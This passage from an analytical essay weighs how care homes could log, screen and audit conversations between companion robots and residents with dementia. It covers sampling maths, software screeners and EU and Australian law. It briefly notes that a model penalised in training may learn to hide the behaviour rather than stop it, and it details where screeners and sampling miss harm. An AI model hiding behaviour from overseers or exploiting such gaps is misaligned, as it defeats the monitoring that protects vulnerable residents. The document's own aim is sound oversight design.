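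This is a strong argument for passing on complaints but a weaker one for storing everything. A good care worker who heard about the unanswered bell would report it without writing down the story about the baby. If Doreen talks to the robot for 20 minutes a day, that is about 120 hours a year. Keeping ten two-minute passages in which she reports pain, fear or missed care would preserve less than 0.3% of it.

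Such a selective log has two drawbacks. Software would have to process everything Doreen says to choose the passages, so she would give up some privacy even if nobody read the rest. And if the software missed a complaint, there would be no full transcript in which to find it later. For someone with Doreen's history, these drawbacks seem worth accepting. If another resident had told her family years ago to record everything, and still seemed content with that, the home would have much less reason to limit recording.

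The robot should also sometimes pass on what Doreen tells it, even if she asks it not to. If she says that a worker hit her and begs it to keep quiet, the robot would be wrong to promise secrecy, just as a human confidant would be. It should tell her that it has to let someone know, and then alert a person with no connection to that worker. Overriding her wishes about one serious disclosure is easier to defend than recording her for a year in case she makes one.

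If a resident refuses the robot altogether and is later found with unexplained bruises, the home should respect her refusal and investigate the bruises. A safeguarding officer can examine her, check the night records and talk to her alone.

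## What carries over from cameras to robot conversations

Suppose Doreen Platt, or someone entitled to decide for her, has agreed that the home may store some of her conversations with the robot. The log could reveal harm by the robot, such as telling her that help was coming when it wasn't. It could also reveal harm by people, for instance if she complained that nobody had answered her bell. The four functions of a camera carry over to such a log unevenly:

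| Function | Camera watching staff | Log of a robot's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Acts on the worker, if she expects someone to review the footage | Acts on the company and the home, if outsiders can read the log |
| Live alarm | Needs a person or program watching the picture | Software can check a reply before the robot speaks it |
| Later evidence | Shows what happened in one place | Records the robot's words well and the resident's less well |
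| Feedback | Each worker has to change | One correction can change every robot of that model |

### The four functions

A camera might deter a care worker who fears dismissal, but a robot has no such fear, so logging its conversations can't deter it. The company that makes the robot and the care home that uses it may fear a lawsuit or a lost contract, but the company often holds the log and decides who reads it. If no outsider can see the conversations, the company's managers have little reason to think anyone will discover a fault they would rather ignore. Fear of lawsuits could even lead the company to store no conversations, so that it has nothing to hand over in court. Deterrence therefore requires a rule that companies keep logs for a set time, and outsiders who choose for themselves which conversations to read.

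Penalising a model in training is the nearest equivalent to punishing it, but the model may learn to hide the penalised behaviour instead of stopping it.

Alarms carry over better, because software can stop a dangerous sentence before anyone hears it, while a fall detector reacts only after the resident has fallen. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots on 500 requests that are riskier for an old person than a young one, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They then added a program that identified the risk and gave the chatbot safety instructions before it replied. The share of safe replies rose from 39.6% to 91.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 89.8% to 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done best without the program.

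A separate check can help because a model may identify a request as risky and still answer it unsafely. When Fan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify risky requests, it identified 95.2% of them, but it answered only 45.0% safely. The models tested date from 2025, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

An alarm about the resident's own needs is harder to handle, because someone still has to go to the resident. A robot that messaged the nurse whenever a resident mentioned pain could cause the same alert fatigue seen in South Australia's trial.

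A robot that turns speech into text already produces a transcript, so the company can keep evidence simply by not deleting it. The robot's half of the transcript is normally exact because the software composed those words before speaking them. The resident's half may contain many errors because speech software often mistranscribes people with dementia. The transcript is therefore better evidence of what the robot told Doreen than of what a worker did to her.

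Robots' biggest advantage may be in feedback. In the hand-washing study, each worker had to change a habit, but if a robot wrongly tells residents that they have had lunch, the company can correct the software in every home at once. It can also replay the old conversation to see whether the new version still makes the mistake, which nobody can do with a nurse. A bad update could also reach every home at once, so a company should try each update in a few homes first.

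### How many conversations someone has to read

A home with 100 residents who each talk to the robot twice a day has about 6,000 conversations a month. Suppose 6 of them are harmful. If people read a random share *s* of the conversations and recognise a share *r* of the harmful ones they read, then with *k* harmful conversations in total

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s × r)ᵏ

The usual calculation assumes that readers recognise every harmful conversation they see, so *r* is 1. The last column shows the result if they recognise only half.

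| What people read in a month | Conversations read | Chance of finding harm if readers recognise all of it | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in one home | 60 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% in one home | 600 | 47% | 26% |
| 1% in each of 100 homes, with results pooled | 6,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

A home that reads 1% of its log will usually find no harm, which is only weak evidence that there is none. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no harm, the statistical "rule of three" puts the true rate below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 60 harmless conversations that limit is 5%, which in this home would be 300 harmful conversations a month. The home would have to read about 39% of its log to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six harmful conversations.

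Pooling works because all the homes use the same software. At five minutes per conversation, each home still reads for only five hours a month. Together the 100 homes would find about six harmful conversations, and each one could lead to a correction for every home. The homes wouldn't need to share transcripts widely, since a reader could describe the fault to the others without giving the resident's name or story.

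The figure for 100 homes assumes that harm is equally common in each. If only one home has the fault, perhaps because someone there entered the wrong mealtimes, samples from the other 99 can't reveal it, and the chance of finding it that month falls back to 6%. Homes should also pool results only for the same version of the software.

Readers of a robot's conversations may not recognise all harm, because a harmful reply can sound kind. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes the companion app Replika encouraging a simulated user with unhealthy eating habits by saying, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." When the user is a resident with dementia, the words alone may not show the danger. "Your lunch is on its way" sounds considerate, and a reader would need the kitchen's records to find out that nobody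 had sent lunch.

A checklist would help people who read the robot's conversations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, has one for conversations with dementia patients. Its items include whether the caregiver agreed, even tacitly, to a plan that could cause physical or medication harm, and whether the caregiver pressured a patient who was becoming more upset. A home should add whether the resident reported missed care and whether the robot promised help.

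People who read the robots' conversations can also focus on those where harm is most likely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters with simulated users in crisis, including an elderly widow. Once the widow was planning suicide, every conversation with each of the four chatbots contained at least five warning signs of harm. The study had only ten conversations per chatbot at each stage, but it makes sense to read the conversations of residents in distress first.

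Suppose 600 of the home's 6,000 conversations involve a distressed resident, and these include 5 of the 6 harmful ones. Reading 60 of those 600 at random gives a 41% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, compared with 6% for reading 60 from the whole log. Someone would still have to read a few conversations without signs of distress, because a resident who wrongly believes she has taken her pills may sound cheerful.

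### Software that reads first

Software has to go through every conversation to pick out the distressed residents. The best field evidence on such screening comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,000 real conversations and flag those that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

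To check the model, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones it had flagged. They found six that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The model had flagged those six and five harmless conversations.

A screener that performed equally well in the home with 6,000 conversations would flag about 56 a month. A person could read those in slightly less time than a 1% random sample and would find all six harmful ones, whereas the random sample would probably include none. Six cases are too few to establish the model's detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%. But even a screener that caught 54% of harmful conversations would give the reader a 99% chance of finding at least one, if its misses were independent.

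Neglect is probably harder to screen for than suicidal talk, which tends to have a more recognisable vocabulary. Even so, one Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and Ash's separate safety classifier didn't react to it. Across the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed, although Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of them. A resident with dementia might call a rough care worker by the name of the resident's late sister, and a general list of warning phrases wouldn't catch that.

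The five standard filters that Fan and colleagues tested detected only 5.7% to 38.0% of requests involving risks specific to old age. Training a small filter on examples raised its detection rate from 35.6% to 96.3%. Giving another filter a written policy, without retraining it, raised its rate from 38.0% to 86.0%.

Those results need some caution because half the test items were risky, whereas harm in a real log should be much rarer. When judging chatbots' replies, the trained filter detected 92.3% of the harmful ones and, based on its published error rates, wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the home with 6,000 conversations would get roughly 350 false alerts a month and five or six true ones, even if the filter judged each conversation only once. Language models also wrote many of the test requests and produced the safe versions by removing the danger from the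 risky ones, so real residents' speech will be less neat than the test items.

The results of checking conversations with software depend heavily on the method. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two ways of checking 294 short mental-health exchanges. In one, a language model gave a verdict. In the other, a model extracted facts and a program applied rules that clinicians had helped write. The two methods agreed on only 35.4% of the outcomes.

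The model giving verdicts called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was there, it found one in 54 of those 55. Its verdicts had also been identical in three repeated runs, so a home can't tell whether a screener is accurate by checking that it gives the same verdict twice. However, the rules raised more false crisis alarms than the verdicts did, in 48.1% of the relevant cases compared with 28.4%.

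A care home should therefore probably ask its software narrow factual questions. "Did the robot say that someone was coming?" is easier to answer than "Was this conversation harmful?", and the home can check the answer against its call-bell records.

Software can also miss most problems or raise mostly false alarms. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models missed 90.7% of the false statements in mental-health chatbots' replies. OpenAI's o3 found every reply that left out something important, but only 18.6% of its flags were correct. A care robot might make such an omission by continuing to talk about the weather after a resident says her hip hurts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of replies with clinicians' ratings. The most common disagreement, about a fifth of the total, was over replies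 that GPT-4o rated as potentially very harmful and a clinician considered best practice.

Most of these models are now well behind the best ones, so current error rates are probably lower. But none of these tests used conversations with people who have dementia or looked for signs of neglect by staff. Before relying on a screener, a company should test it on such conversations, with the residents' agreement and with clinicians deciding what it should have flagged.

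### Duties to log, keep and report

Current law does little to make companies keep records of an ordinary companion robot's conversations. American companion-chatbot laws mostly require companies to provide notices and respond to suicidal talk. European law imposes more detailed duties, but they largely depend on how it classifies the robot.

| Rules | Do they cover a companion robot? | From | What they require |
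|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Yes | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Only for certain uses, such as inferring emotions from faces | 2 December 2027 | Logs, retention and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Only some, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, if it has powered moving parts | 20 January 2027 | Safety of the machine |
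| AI rules to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Only if its AI counts as high-risk | By 2 August 2028 | Requirements based on the AI Act's |
| Australia's incident scheme | It covers the home's care, including care involving a robot | Current version since 1 November 2025 | Incident records and reports |

Under the AI Act, only high-risk systems have to log events automatically. Their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley notes that the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI kept its date of 2 August 2026. That duty doesn't require anyone to store conversations.

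The Act's list of high-risk uses includes inferring emotions from a person's face or voice and monitoring employees' performance, but not keeping someone company. A care home that used software to rate care workers from residents' conversations might therefore be using a high-risk system even if the robot wasn't one. A robot sold as a medical device could also be high-risk if it needed outside approval.

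Even then, the Act requires logs of events that help identify risks, and those logs might not include the words of a conversation. Robot models on sale before the relevant deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, and it isn't obvious whether replacing a robot's language model would count.

Whether the EU's Machinery Regulation covers a robot depends on whether the robot has powered moving parts. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2025). CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes its definition of machinery as linked parts with a drive system, "at least one of which moves". A humanoid like Abi would qualify if it were sold in Europe, but a talking doll with no motor would not. The European Parliament's summary lists outside checks for safety components that use machine learning and can change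 their own behaviour, but a robot's conversation software isn't normally a safety component.

The July changes also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself a machine. A company might therefore have to record why its robot collided with a resident, but not why it told a resident that she had eaten.

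Australia's rules are based on the harm done and apply to the care provider. Under the Serious Incident Response Scheme, as it has stood since 1 November 2025, providers must report the most serious incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. These include any injury or distress that needs medical or psychological treatment. Providers have 30 days for other reportable incidents (Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, *Reportable incidents and SIRS*). They must also record all incidents in their own system (Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, *Reportable incidents*, 2025).

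Under this scheme a robot can't commit neglect, because the definition covers only providers, workers and the people responsible for running the service. But if a resident stopped ringing for staff because the robot kept telling her that help was coming, and they then left her without care for hours, the home might have to report its own neglect. The Australian Department of Health's *Serious Incident Response Scheme (SIRS)* extends the reporting duty to providers of assistive technology. A company that only sells a robot to a home is presumably not such a provider.

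The scheme doesn't require homes to keep or read conversation logs, and its reporting deadlines start when the provider becomes aware. The guidance doesn't specify whether an unread complaint in a log counts as awareness. If it doesn't, a home can avoid some reports by not reading its logs. Regulators could remove that incentive by treating a home as aware of any complaint its robot recorded more than, say, seven days ago.

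Under the Australian guidance, providers must assess how an incident affected someone who can't describe it or doesn't remember it, for instance by noticing that she has become withdrawn or afraid of certain people. A conversation log could help if it showed that a talkative resident had almost stopped speaking since the incident, though illness might have the same effect.

### Ways of checking the conversations

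**Full storage** is the only design that lets an investigator go back for something that everyone missed. An investigator could find, for example, that a resident had asked for food increasingly often over six months, and researchers could test new screening software on the old conversations. The drawback is that every secret Doreen tells the robot stays on a server, where a thief, a future owner of the company or a curious employee might read it. Storage alone also protects nobody, as Muckamore showed, and a family may wrongly assume that someone is reading the conversations.

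**Short retention with flagged extracts** avoids most of that exposure. The company could delete ordinary conversations after 90 days and keep only passages that contain a complaint or a possible error by the robot. Ninety days is about twice the median time that Japanese municipalities took to confirm abuse by care staff. An extract can mislead, because "she hit me" may come from a story about a sister in 1950. Keeping a few minutes of conversation on either side would help. Complaints that the software misses are a bigger problem, because nobody can count them without reading some unflagged conversations. Stamatis and colleagues used a random sample of 600 for this purpose.

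**On-device screening** goes further by checking the conversation inside the robot, or on a computer in the home, and sending out only the flagged passages. This is technically realistic. The filter that did best in Fan and colleagues' test was fairly small, and OpenAI has released screening models that anyone can download and run with their own written policy. But OpenAI's models handle only text, so errors in the transcript would affect their screening. A secure device would also prevent outsiders from seeing what the filter had missed.

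Fan and colleagues suggest letting care institutions edit the rules, so that one home could be stricter about money and a family stricter about falls. This is sensible for most risks, but a manager could also remove the rule covering complaints about staff, and nobody outside the home would notice. Somebody independent of the home should set minimum rules that the home can add to but not remove.

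**Independent readers** give the company and the home something to fear, because they have less reason to overlook a fault. If they work across many homes, they can also pool what they find. But many residents would dislike having strangers read their private conversations more than having a machine do it. Independent readers also don't know the residents, so they can't tell whether someone's daughter really visited. The home would have to supply visiting, meal and call-bell records, which would expose still more of the resident's life. The readers should choose their own sample, because a company that picks the conversations can leave out the bad ones.

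**Observation in person** requires no log. With Doreen's agreement, an advocate could sit nearby while the robot talks to her, notice that her cup is out of reach, and ask her what she thinks of the robot. The advocate could also get help immediately. Staff may behave better while the advocate is there, as they did for inspectors at Muckamore, but the advocate can still see how the robot responds to Doreen. The main limit is time, since observing 60 conversations would take 20 hours if each lasts 20 minutes, four times as long as reading the transcripts. Doreen may also say less with someone listening.

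The designs work better in combination. The home with 6,000 conversations could screen them on site and delete the ordinary ones after 90 days. Each month, independent readers would review the flagged conversations and 60 others chosen at random from residents for whom someone had given valid consent. The reading would take about ten hours if the screener flagged as few conversations as the one in the Ash study, but closer to 35 if it raised 350 false alerts, like the filter in the *GrandGuard* test. In that case, the home should fix the screener before hiring more readers. Because a screener can't flag what residents don't say, an advocate could also spend an afternoon a month with those whose logs are nearly empty.
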